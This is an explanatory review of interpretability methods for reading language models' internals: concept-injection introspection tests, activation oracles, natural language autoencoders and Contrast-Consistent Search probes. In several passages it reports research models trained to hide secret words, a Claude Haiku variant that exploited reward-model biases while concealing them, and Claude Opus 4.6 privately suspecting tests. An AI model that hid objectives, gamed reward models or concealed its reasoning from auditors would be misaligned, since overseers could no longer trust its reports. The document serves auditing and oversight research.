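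Lederman and Mahowald asked stranger questions that were closer in form to the original. At many layers, Qwen said "yes" about as often when asked whether another model had received an injection as when asked about itself. At a setting where it did better on that question, it still reported feeling as though it had hands 29% of the time, and it agreed in 16% of coherent replies that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said "yes" more often than that to the question about itself.

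A bias towards "yes" therefore explains some of the detections, perhaps most of them in small models, but it can't explain how a model picks the right word out of ten. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports a test that injected the difference between two concept vectors in both directions. If detection came from a push along a single "yes" direction, reversing the vector should prevent it, but the model reported an injection in both directions for 23% of pairs of easily detected concepts.

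The injected word might also leak into the output. This probably explains many of the correct names, as the experiment that stopped the injection early suggests. It doesn't explain a "yes" that comes before any mention of the concept, or answers that consist of a position label. The model might also say "yes" because that lets it go on to discuss the injected concept. To test this, Lindsey invited Opus 4.1 to discuss any concept if it detected nothing, and it still detected 18% of injections.

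The model may instead be detecting oddness in general, whatever its source, and this is harder to rule out. In the original design, "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) separated them by adding trials in which the oddness came from the text: the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept, and its activations were left alone. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported injections on these trials. Even when given a third option, that someone had manipulated the prompt, neither model could reliably distinguish prompt manipulation from injection.

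Odd text isn't always enough to make a model report an injection, though. When Lederman and Mahowald made a model open with "Bread" for no reason and injected nothing, it never reported an injection. General oddness also doesn't explain how a model could identify a particular position or concept. But it fits quite well with a model simply answering "yes" when asked about an injection, including the many cases where it then guesses "apple" as the concept.

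Whether detecting an unusual internal state counts as introspection depends on the definition. Singh and colleagues want evidence that the model represents its own states as states, because a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some number gets too large could be very accurate without doing so. Zou and colleagues think that detecting an internal change can be introspective if the report depends on the change through an internal route and doesn't merely translate it into words. For someone who wants to use the reports, the definition matters less than which claims they support. In the larger models, there is fairly good support for the claim that something is unusual, but not for the claim that a researcher injected a thought about apples.

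### What the reports are worth

Suppose half of all trials contain an injection, and a model detects 20% of those injections and never gives a false alarm. A "yes" would then mean that an injection had certainly occurred. A "no" would be only weak evidence that nothing was injected, since it lowers the chance of an injection from 50% to 44%.

A model's report of an unusual internal state would also be weaker evidence outside the laboratory. Zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 3%. If one conversation in a thousand involved an unusual state, and the model detected 20% of them with a 3% false-alarm rate, then 100,000 conversations would produce about 20 correct reports and 3,000 false ones. Nobody knows how well either rate applies to ordinary conversations, where the states arise naturally and no one has a record of the right answer.

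A researcher can therefore treat these reports, like a probe's findings, as leads to test by intervention. A report is useful if it suggests a place to look that the researcher would otherwise have missed. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, by Song, Lederman and colleagues, uses a similar comparison to define introspection, counting a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than anything an outsider could do with the same or less computation. This standard is hard to meet when the outsider can use a probe, or a second model trained to translate activations into text.

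Even a perfect report of this kind would be a claim only about the model. When Opus 4.1 correctly reports "bread", the concept is in its activations because Lindsey put it there, so the report is not evidence about actual bread.

Experiments with images show that a model can easily confuse what it sees with a thought injected into it. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues asked Gemma to state separately what it saw and what thought, if any, someone had injected. When they showed it a blank grey image, it listed the injected concept as something it saw in 23% of trials, and doubling the injection strength raised this to 51%. Gemma also made the opposite mistake. With a differently worded prompt and no injection, it reported an injected thought for 93% of pictures of objects, such as "temptation" for an apple.

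When the researchers injected concepts at the positions where the model processes the image, Gemma described pizzas in a photograph of a zebra. When the prompt asked for an ordinary caption and didn't mention thoughts or injections, up to 87% of captions included an injected object that wasn't in the photograph.

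## Can activations be translated into claims that can be checked?

Gemma was not trained to tell an injected thought from a picture. But researchers can train a copy of a model solely to describe the original's activations in words. The original is called the target model, and its weights stay fixed. Unlike a probe, the copy can make a claim about something nobody chose in advance, such as "the user is a native Russian speaker".

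It is hard to choose what to train the copy on because nobody has a list of what an activation contains. Activation oracles learn from questions whose answers researchers already have. Natural language autoencoders don't need these answers, because they learn from how well a second model can rebuild the activation from its description.

### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned copies of four language models, which they call oracles, on about a million examples. Each example pairs some activations with a question and its answer. The question might ask what tone the assistant's instructions call for, whether a film review is positive, or which words come just before the ones that produced the activations. The researchers know the answers because they have the original text. To ask an oracle about an activation, they rescale the activation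 and add it to the oracle's own activations at a placeholder in the question, much as in concept injection.

The oracles were then tested on information that did not appear in any text. Some of the target models had learned to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. An oracle for Gemma 2 9B named the word 21% of the time, although it had been trained only on activations from the original model. The best earlier method for reading a model's internals did so 4% of the time. On one of the three secret-keeping tasks, though, a method that used only prompts did better than the oracle.

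### How an autoencoder trains

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) starts with two copies of the target model. One, the verbalizer, takes an activation and writes a description of it. The other, a shortened copy called the reconstructor, estimates the activation from the description alone.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense when it receives an activation, so training begins with examples. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and guesses what a model reading them would be thinking about. The verbalizer learns to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the guesses. After that, the two train together without Claude's help:

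1. The target model processes a piece of text, and the researchers record its activation, h, at one layer.
2. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of h.
3. The reconstructor turns each description into an estimate, ĥ.
4. Each description earns a higher reward the closer ĥ is to h.
5. The verbalizer's weights shift to make the high-scoring descriptions more likely, a method called reinforcement learning. The reconstructor's weights shift to bring its estimates closer to h.

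A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model helps to keep the descriptions readable.

The reconstruction loss is the average squared distance between h and ĥ. To put it on a familiar scale, the researchers compare it with the loss from always guessing the average activation:

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (reconstruction loss) ÷ (average squared distance from the mean)

A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the mean, and a score of 1 means it is perfect. Suppose the only activations are (3, 1) for the toast sentence and (1, 2) for the tyre sentence, so the mean is (2, 1.5).

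| Activation | Description | Estimate | Squared error | Squared distance from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | "Someone is making breakfast" | (2.5, 1) | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| (1, 2) | "Advice on looking after a car" | (1.5, 1.5) | 0.5 | 1.25 |

The loss is the average of 0.25 and 0.5, which is 0.375, so the fraction of variance explained is 1 − 0.375 ÷ 1.25 = 0.7. If the verbalizer had described the toast sentence as advice about a car, the estimate would have been (1.5, 1.5) and the squared error would have been 2.5, so training would make that description less likely.

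The real autoencoders, which also rescale every activation to the same length, typically scored 0.3 to 0.4 after the opening examples and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end.

### What a good reconstruction guarantees

Reconstruction is a self-supervised consistency check that compares the reconstructed activation with the original. A high score means that this particular reconstructor can roughly recover the activation from the description. It doesn't mean that the description is true, and a score of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of the claims are correct.

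The verbalizer might write "A chef called Marcel is making breakfast" about a text with no chef in it. If the name makes no difference to the reconstructor, the estimate is still (2.5, 1) and the reward is the same. The false detail could even raise the reward if the verbalizer mentions Marcel only when the text is about breakfast.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that no reconstruction score can rule out misleading descriptions. Suppose the verbalizer swapped "toast" and "tyres" in every description, and the reconstructor first swapped them back. Every score would stay the same, but anyone who read the descriptions literally would think the toast sentence was about tyres.

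Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for private codes of this sort by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their order and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on ordinary meaning. Denamganaï gave descriptions to a reconstructor from another family of autoencoders. It did no worse than the original reconstructor for Qwen2.5-7B, but the original did better on some tests for Gemma 3 12B.

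Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that, even without a code, a description can identify an activation and still explain it wrongly. Denamganaï's experiments support them. For each of about 95 conversations per model, a language model judge had to pick a true account out of a line-up. The scores measure how much the evidence improved the judge's ranking, from 0% (its performance on shuffled evidence) to 100% (a perfect ranking).

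When the false accounts came from different conversations, judges working from Qwen's descriptions or activations scored 58–74%. When the false accounts were copies of the true one with one or two details changed, a judge with the descriptions scored only 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. With the transcript, it scored 92–100%. With an activation oracle's answers, it scored 19%, little better than with the descriptions.

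We might expect this from the training, because the reward depends on how close the estimate comes to one activation, not on whether the description rules out a similar but false account.

### How often the descriptions are false

When Claude Opus 4.6 read the opening line of a couplet about a carrot, its verbalizer correctly suggested that Claude was planning to use "rabbit" as the rhyme. The verbalizer also quoted a line, "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", that was not in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such false claims about the text were common. During training, their rate stayed roughly flat, while the descriptions became more informative on tests with known answers but less well written.

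The flat rate is a little surprising, because deleting a true claim from a description hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, so further training might have favoured true claims. But the difference was noisy, and the quality of the reconstruction is only weak evidence about whether any single claim is true. Denamganaï cites an experiment in which other researchers began the training with implausible descriptions. The resulting autoencoder reconstructed activations nearly as well as a normal one, though its descriptions contained about a tenth as many plausible claims.

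The developers recommend reading the descriptions for their themes, which are right more often than names or quotations. They also put more trust in claims that recur at several nearby positions in the text, and those claims were true more often. Recurrence is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because the same verbalizer wrote every description and could easily repeat a mistake.

Another approach is to reward true claims directly. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) did this with a language model judge that compared each claim with the text and several possible continuations. (Mossing also helped develop the original method.) The judge reduced false claims, but using it throughout training made the descriptions vague. For a notice about a Korean language programme that was giving out Cornell gift cards, the ordinary verbalizer named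 both Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the one trained with the judge throughout wrote "likely university setting". Using the judge only for the last 50 rounds of training improved accuracy with much less vagueness.

Vague claims are more often true but give people less to check. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) cite a finding that about half of activation oracles' free-text answers on safety tasks were too generic to check.

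These error rates all concern claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. Nobody has measured the error rate for claims about what the target model is thinking. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, acknowledges that those claims could have the same problem.

### Does the claim come from the target model?

A correct description may still reveal nothing about the target model. The copy might recover the input text from the activations and then answer from its own knowledge, which researchers call text inversion. If someone gives the target model "United States" and asks the copy about the currency, the answer "dollar" could come from either model's knowledge.

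*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) compared two methods, Patchscopes and LIT, with a Llama model that received only the text. LIT is an earlier method of the same kind as activation oracles. On questions like the one about currency, the text-only model and LIT were each right 64% of the time, and Patchscopes was right 38% of the time.

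They then fine-tuned target models on facts about fictional people, which the copies had never encountered. When a person's country fitted their name, LIT named it 72% of the time. This fell to 3% when the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, and to zero when both people and facts were pure fantasy. So the copy had apparently been guessing from the names. In the reverse experiment, only the copy had learned about the fantasy people. When asked to read the activations of a target model that knew nothing about them, it gave their "correct" favourite food 45% of the time, although that information can't have come from the target.

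Karvonen and colleagues reply that broader training helps. On their version of the shuffled test, accuracy on open models rose from about 5% without training to about 14%, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. These scores are modest, but text inversion doesn't easily explain them, because the text contained only a name.

The secret-word tests are even better evidence, because when a target model has just received the prompt "Hint me", the secret word isn't in the text, so a verbalizer can't produce it by recovering the text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied verbalizers to models with secret words that the verbalizers hadn't trained on, and the descriptions stated the word at 14–27% of positions.

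Bazzani and Mossing tested a different kind of hidden knowledge by asking Qwen3-8B to judge a writer's native language, a writer's age group or the period of a book. Qwen was nearly always more accurate when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the text itself. It had apparently picked up clues that it couldn't report when asked. However, the clues were still in the text, and Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was more accurate using the text alone than Qwen was with either input. Some of Qwen's accuracy with the descriptions may also have come from Claude Sonnet, which wrote the verbalizer's opening examples.

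*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) recommends tests that would be hard for a monitor without access to the activations. It also points out that oracles would still be useful if another method matched them on every task, because it is worth knowing whether a specific activation contains particular information.

The readers would be most valuable for learning facts about the target's processing that can't be determined from the transcript. Denamganaï tested whether they could reveal when a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, which could be checked by running the model again without the hint. A linear probe could detect this influence from the activation, but the readers' descriptions never mentioned the hint, and judges recovered little of the information from them. Bazzani and Mossing found that further training didn't improve their verbalizers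 on a similar test. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise, though that wouldn't explain the success of Denamganaï's probe.

### Blind spots and confidence

An oracle can also fail to report something that is plainly in the activations. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained oracles on activations from models that were hiding a secret word. The oracle trained on the model whose secret word was "leaf" was worse at finding "leaf", although one would expect that training to help.

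| Oracle's training | Named the hidden word exactly |
|---|---|
| Activations from the original model | 94% |
| Activations from a model hiding a different word | 71% |
| Activations from a model hiding the same word | 35% |

These figures are for target models that gave hints and were trained only on the word game. All the oracles did worse on models that refused to discuss the secret, and the differences were smaller.

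Probes could still find the word inside the oracle that failed to say it, so the information was present in the oracle but missing from its answer. The oracle may have learned to ignore the word because it appeared in every training example and never helped answer a question. If so, an oracle trained on a model could leave out that model's most constant traits, which would be a problem for auditors.

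The oracles also give no useful warning when they are wrong. Torrielli and colleagues tested four of them on secret words, 6,000 times for each method of measuring confidence. When asked for a confidence between 0 and 100, the oracle for Gemma 2 9B output 100 almost every time, although it was right only 22% of the time. For the Qwen3.6-27B oracle, average confidence was higher when it was wrong than when it was right.

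Asking the same question twenty times and counting how often the most common answer came up worked better than relying on the oracle's stated confidence. In one example, where the secret word was "blue", the oracle gave a right answer and a wrong one, and stated 100% confidence in both. The repeated answers agreed 75% of the time for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one.

Giving the oracles a list of possible answers helped even more. When Torrielli and colleagues had them score twenty candidate words, accuracy rose from 22–43% to 53–65%. Many of the wrong answers in free text had been words such as "secret" and "password". The oracles therefore had more information than their free-text answers showed, but an auditor looking for an unknown objective has no list to give them.

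### Checking the claims in practice

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the verbalizer described the user as a Russian speaker well before any Russian appeared in the reply, and even before the user mentioned vodka. They guessed that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer still in its original language, and later found such examples in the data. The description was useful evidence about Claude but not about the user, because the inference that the user was Russian relied on spurious cues.

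To check the "rabbit" description, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", made similar edits to the rest, and ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two estimated activations to Claude's activations, which made Claude rhyme with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This is evidence that the description identified something Claude was using, even though it also contained the invented line about a white jacket.

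A larger test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Its training data included fake research on the biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The model then learned to exploit these biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. An AI auditor had to find the common cause of these behaviors. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded in 12–15% of attempts with an autoencoder and in less than 3% with other tools.

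The autoencoder never trained on the fake research, but its verbalizer began as a copy of the altered Haiku, so the verbalizer's weights already held that knowledge. Some of its claims may therefore have come from those weights rather than the activations, though this matters less here because the target had the same knowledge. The result also suggests that training an autoencoder on an altered model needn't create a blind spot. But the choice of layer was critical. Autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases without connecting them to reward models.

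Claims about what a model suspects are the hardest to check. The descriptions indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested in 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. In a test of destructive behaviour while coding, the figure was 16%, though Claude never said so in its replies. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had no record of Claude's real suspicions to compare these figures with, so they tried to change the suspicions. Adding a vector for being tested raised the figures, and subtracting it lowered them. Rewriting the tests to look more realistic lowered the figures or left them unchanged.

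That supports using the figures to compare one test with another. But 26% isn't an estimate of how often Claude believed it was being tested, because the researchers sampled fifty positions in each reply and counted the reply if even one description mentioned a test. Sampling more positions would probably have given a higher percentage.

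## Can logical consistency alone find what a model takes to be true?

Nobody has a list of what a language model takes to be true, so we can't train a probe on one. Training it on labels of what people take to be true is risky, because the probe might learn to recognise human opinion, including its mistakes. But whatever a model takes to be true should follow some logical rules. For example, if it treats "cats are mammals" as true, it should treat "cats are not mammals" as false.

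In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) used this rule to build Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which looks for a direction in a model's activations along which a statement and its negation get opposite truth values. CCS needs no labels and doesn't use the model's own answers. The researchers wanted it to work even when those answers were false, since a model trained to imitate people may repeat their misconceptions, and one trained to please people may learn to make errors they can't detect.

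### Contrast pairs

CCS has five steps:

1. The researcher takes a set of yes-or-no questions and answers each one both ways. "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No" form a contrast pair. One of the two is true, but the researcher doesn't need to know which.
2. The model processes both texts, and the researcher records the activation at the end of each.
3. The researcher normalises the activations by subtracting the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" text, and the average "No" activation from each "No" text.
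4. A linear probe converts each normalised activation into a probability that the text is true, using the same logistic function as the bread probe.
5. Training adjusts the probe to reduce a loss that measures how far the probabilities break the rules of logic. The model's own weights stay fixed.

Step 3 removes the most obvious difference between the two texts, which is their last word. A probe that detected only this word would be perfectly consistent but would answer "yes" to everything. Suppose the "Yes" texts average 6 along some direction and the "No" texts average 2. If the cat question's "Yes" text is at 7 and its "No" text is at 1, subtracting these averages gives 1 and −1. The results measure only how each text differs from others with the same ending.

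### The loss

Write p(yes) for the probability that the "Yes" text is true, and p(no) for the probability that the "No" text is true. For each pair,

loss = (p(yes) − (1 − p(no)))² + (the smaller of p(yes) and p(no))²

The first term measures consistency, and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by assigning 0.5 to every text, so the second term penalises a lack of confidence. The second term wouldn't be enough alone either, because a probe could make it zero by assigning both texts a probability of 0.

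| p(yes) | p(no) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The probe's final answer is the average of p(yes) and 1 − p(no), which is 0.9 for the top row and 0.1 for the bottom one. These answers are opposite but have the same loss. The loss is therefore the same for a probe that is right about every question as for one that is wrong about every question, and telling them apart takes one bit of outside information.

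Burns and colleagues used the test labels to decide which side of the probe meant "true", by scoring the probe both ways round and keeping the better score. They also describe a way to decide this without labels, in principle. If statements A and B fall on opposite sides, exactly one of them is true, so "A and B" is false, and the side it falls on is the false side. This only works if the model also evaluates compound statements.

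Choosing the better score means that no probe can score below 50%, which makes bad probes look better than they are. Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, tested untrained probes with random weights. They averaged 75% on some easy datasets, so random probes are a fairer baseline than 50%. CCS still did better than the random probes.

### What the method achieved in 2022

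Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, which ranged from film reviews to common-sense questions. CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for zero-shot prompting, which asks the model directly without examples. These averages leave out one model that had been trained on nine of the datasets. A probe trained on the correct labels reached 83.7%, so the activations contained a good deal of information that CCS missed.

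The probes picked up more than the quirks of one dataset, since a probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% across the datasets. They also did more than recover the model's answers. In one test, the researchers arranged the text so that the model's output should have been of little use, and CCS scored 93.7% while a method based on the output scored 71.6%.

They also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with absurd answers, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. Most models were unaffected. For UnifiedQA, the accuracy of direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The unfamiliar text may have disrupted the model's answers without leading it to imitate falsehoods, since a prefix of correct answers had a similar effect. The researchers didn't test a model that was actively lying.

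### Any feature will do

Burns and colleagues reasoned that few features other than truth would satisfy these rules. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that every yes-or-no feature of the questions satisfies them.

A probe could track only whether a question mentions an animal, giving p(yes) = 1 and p(no) = 0 when it does, and p(yes) = 0 and p(no) = 1 when it doesn't. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so the loss is zero, the lowest possible. But this probe would answer "yes" to both "Are cats mammals?" and "Are cats reptiles?"

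The general proof is just as short. Let h be any feature that equals 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, and set p(yes) = h and p(no) = 1 − h. Then

loss = (h − (1 − (1 − h)))² + (the smaller of h and 1 − h)² = 0 + 0

and the probe's answer to each question is h. The loss compares each statement only with its own negation, so nothing in it prevents a cat from being both a mammal and a reptile.

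A second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. For any probe and any set of questions, replacing each probability p for those questions with 1 − p, so that 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.1 and 0.9, leaves the loss unchanged. A probe's answers can therefore be changed to any pattern without affecting the loss. The theorem requires the confidence term to treat probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike, which it does after a small correction that Farquhar and colleagues made to the original formula.

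### Banana, Shed and Alice

The theorems show that these probes exist, but not that training finds them, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model. They used film reviews, with "positive" and "negative" in place of "yes" and "no", and trained probes from 50 random starting points.

With ordinary prompts, the probes classified the reviews well. The researchers then added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing, and many of the CCS probes could tell the Banana prompts from the Shed prompts 100% of the time. A probe trained on correct labels could still classify the reviews, so the model still had the information.

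Real data are unlikely to contain anything so odd, so the next experiment added an opinion, such as "Alice thinks it is positive", again chosen at random. The probes accurately predicted Alice's opinion but not the actual sentiment. The researchers point out that the probes might only have detected whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt, so the result doesn't quite show that the probes had found a representation of what Alice believes.

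In a third experiment, the prompt didn't state the opinion. In the examples at the start of the prompt, Alice identifies the topic of a text correctly, but gives a wrong answer when the text is about a company because she dislikes capitalism. When a new text was about a company, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer. They did relatively well on other topics, so they hadn't failed to learn the task.

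T5-FLAN-XXL, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, was less affected. Alice had to repeat her opinion several times before the probes clearly tracked it, and her anti-capitalism had no visible effect on their accuracy.

### How a linear probe finds a banana

A linear probe can't represent every feature covered by the theorems. With a few hundred contrast pairs and activations of several thousand numbers, it can fit almost any set of answers on the training questions, but it will work on new questions only if it uses a feature that the model represents. The theorems therefore don't establish how often CCS will fail in practice, which depends on what the model represents and how strongly.

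The probes sometimes overfit. Roger found that their loss on new questions was sometimes higher than 0.2, the loss a probe would get by giving every answer a probability of 0.4. Many of the probes' final answers were still right, because averaging the two probabilities can hide a mistake in one of them.

It is odd that a linear probe can find Banana at all. Both texts in a pair end with the same word, so a probe that detected "Banana" alone would give p(yes) = p(no) = 1, for a loss of 2. It has to detect a combination of the label and the word:

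| Label | Last word | Probability from the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Banana | 1 |
| Negative | Banana | 0 |
| Positive | Shed | 0 |
| Negative | Shed | 1 |

This pattern is an exclusive or (XOR), meaning it is true when exactly one of "positive" and "Shed" is present. No weighted sum of the two features produces it, so a linear probe can detect it only if the model has a separate direction for the combination. Marks (2024) reports in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* that models do have such directions, even for combinations with no apparent use. One explanation from the discussion that followed is that these directions are an accidental side effect of the model representing one feature slightly differently when another is present.

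Such accidents may matter little if the directions are weak compared with those for ordinary features. But CCS can't ignore all combinations, because truth is one of them here. The text "the sentiment of this example is positive" is true when the review is positive and false when it is negative, so its truth depends on both the review and the label.

Salience seems to decide which feature wins. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain why. Let X and Y be the positions of a pair's two texts along some direction after normalisation, so that each averages zero over the dataset. The variance of the gap between them is

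Var(X − Y) = E(X²) + E(Y²) − 2E(XY)

where E means the average over all pairs. The first two terms are large when the texts lie far from zero, which makes the probe confident. The last term adds to the total when X and Y have opposite signs, which makes the probe consistent. A direction along which the gaps vary a lot therefore tends to have a low CCS loss, whatever it represents.

That suggests looking for the direction of greatest variance without using the loss at all, which is what a standard statistical method called principal component analysis (PCA) does. Burns and colleagues had already tried PCA on the gaps and got 70.1%, almost as good as CCS. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods gave the same answers more often than their accuracies alone would predict. PCA still relies on logic, because the contrast pairs are built from opposite answers, but the consistency loss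 seems to add very little.

Salience also explains why the methods didn't always find the inserted words. In Chinchilla's activations for a dataset of topics, the right answer was more salient than Banana or Shed, and PCA mostly found it. CCS sometimes found the answer and sometimes the word, depending on its random starting point. A researcher who doesn't know the answers can't tell in advance which feature will be more salient. In broader tests, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) found that most methods, including CCS, still picked the most salient feature.

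### Removing the distraction

It may be possible to remove a salient distraction before training the probe. Laurito and colleagues do this with cluster normalisation. They average the two activations in each pair, which cancels much of what differs between the texts, such as the label, and keeps what they share, such as "Banana". A clustering algorithm then groups similar averages, and nobody has to specify what they have in common. Finally, the researchers normalise the activations within each cluster instead of across the whole dataset.

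Suppose "Banana" adds 3 to the gap between the two texts and "Shed" subtracts 3, while a positive review adds 1 and a negative one subtracts 1.

| Review | Last word | Gap | Gap after cluster normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Banana | 4 | 1 |
| Negative | Banana | 2 | −1 |
| Positive | Shed | −2 | 1 |
| Negative | Shed | −4 | −1 |

The gaps average zero overall, so ordinary normalisation doesn't change them, and a probe that classifies by the sign of the gap learns to identify the last word. The average gap is 3 in the Banana cluster and −3 in the Shed cluster. Subtracting each cluster's average from its gaps leaves only the effect of the review.

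When prompts to Mistral-7B, an open model, ended in random words, cluster normalisation raised CCS's accuracy from 53% to 77% and PCA's from 51% to 81%. A probe trained on correct labels scored 94%. When the prompts included Alice's opinion, cluster normalisation raised CCS's accuracy from 56% to 77%, but PCA's only from 68% to 69%.

Laurito and colleagues also found that, on most of their models, Alice's opinion distracted probes somewhat less than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. They couldn't reproduce one result, on the topic dataset, with any of three models. So the failures are real but vary with the model, as we would expect if they depend on salience.

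Cluster normalisation works on a distraction that both texts in a pair share and that splits the dataset into groups. A speaker's view of whether each statement is true would differ between the two texts, as truth does, so averaging the pair would cancel both, and the clusters would not reflect the speaker's view.

### Models that give Bob the wrong answers

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) tested whether probes follow the truth when a model's answers depend on who is in the prompt. The team fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 datasets, making 96 "quirky" models. Each answers correctly when the prompt mentions Alice but makes a systematic mistake when the prompt mentions Bob. In the addition task, for example, a sum counts as correct for Bob if its first digit is one too high, as in 45 + 32 = 87.

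The researchers trained probes on easy questions for Alice and tested them on hard questions for Bob. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a true statement above a false one, so guessing would score 0.5. A probe trained on Bob's wrong answers scored 0.53, and one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts scored 0.87. The results below are the share of the gap between these two scores that each method recovered.

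| Method | Trained on Alice's easy questions | Trained on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Best probe with labels | 75% | Not applicable |
| CCS | 54% | 15% |
| PCA | 54% | 36% |

The best probe scored 0.79 on questions that the model answered wrongly. The models evidently still represented the correct answer, most usefully in their middle layers. Probes on later layers sometimes matched Bob's answers instead.

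CCS rarely followed Bob. When it did badly on his questions, it had usually done badly on Alice's too, so a researcher could test it on questions with known answers and get some idea of how it would do on others. This is an advantage over the probes trained with labels, which were less predictable with Bob.

The right-hand column is the more realistic test of an unsupervised method, because someone who doesn't know the answers may not know when the model is answering truthfully either. CCS did much worse there, even though the researchers used correct labels to decide which of its outputs meant "true" and which meant "false". Much of its success in the other column therefore came from the choice of training questions, which is itself a kind of supervision. CCS was also sensitive to the wording of the questions. When the researchers varied it for Mistral 7B, the share of the gap that CCS recovered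 fell from 67% to zero.

### Whose beliefs?

Suppose a probe's answer to "Is the Great Wall of China visible from the Moon?" is "yes". It could be reporting one of three things:

- **What is true.** The answer is no, so the probe is wrong. Checking this takes evidence from outside the model.
- **What the model represents some speaker as believing.** The speaker might be Alice, or a typical person writing online. If the probe is right about this, changing the speaker should change its answer.
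- **What the model believes.** This answer should stay the same when the speaker changes, and it should affect what the model does when it has no speaker to imitate.

All three can satisfy the rule about negation, because someone who thinks the wall is visible from the Moon doesn't also think it isn't. They also give the same answer to most easy questions, so high accuracy on a standard dataset can't show which of them a probe has found.

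Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested whether small changes to a prompt would affect the probes. They told the model that "Professor Smith" had instructions to interpret each question literally and avoid common myths. The probes became more accurate, though the facts hadn't changed. Laurito and colleagues ran a similar test on Mistral-7B, and CCS's accuracy rose from 66% to 76%. It rose to 73% with instructions that didn't mention a professor, so the change didn't depend mainly on imitating an expert. Cluster normalisation made almost no difference.

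Farquhar and colleagues argue that a probe for the model's own knowledge shouldn't depend on such instructions. But the instructions may have made the model actively evaluate whether the text is true, which Burns and colleagues had warned CCS requires. The experiment can't show whether the model adopted a more careful speaker's beliefs or checked its own.

Some researchers hoped that a model would have only a few features resembling truth, so that they could examine each one and pick out the model's beliefs. Roger searched repeatedly, requiring each new direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones, and found at least 20 that were nearly as accurate as the original. On UnifiedQA, excluding the first direction lowered accuracy only from 92% to 91%. One of the developers of CCS replied that these might all be versions of the same feature, since many different planes can separate two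 distant clusters. This fits Roger's finding that accuracy fell to chance after removing a single direction, the difference between the average true and average false activations. The developer also doubted that models of the time had beliefs in any deep sense.

More rules of logic would exclude some of the wrong features. EleutherAI, a research group, proposed adding paraphrase invariance, which requires a probe to give statements with the same meaning about the same probability. Labelling by coherence goes further and looks for whole sets of answers that fit together. Rules like these could exclude Banana, and might prevent a cat from being labelled both a mammal and a reptile. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that such rules would exclude Alice, because a speaker's beliefs can be consistent too. They expect language models to represent the beliefs of many people and groups, since this helps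 to predict what those people write.

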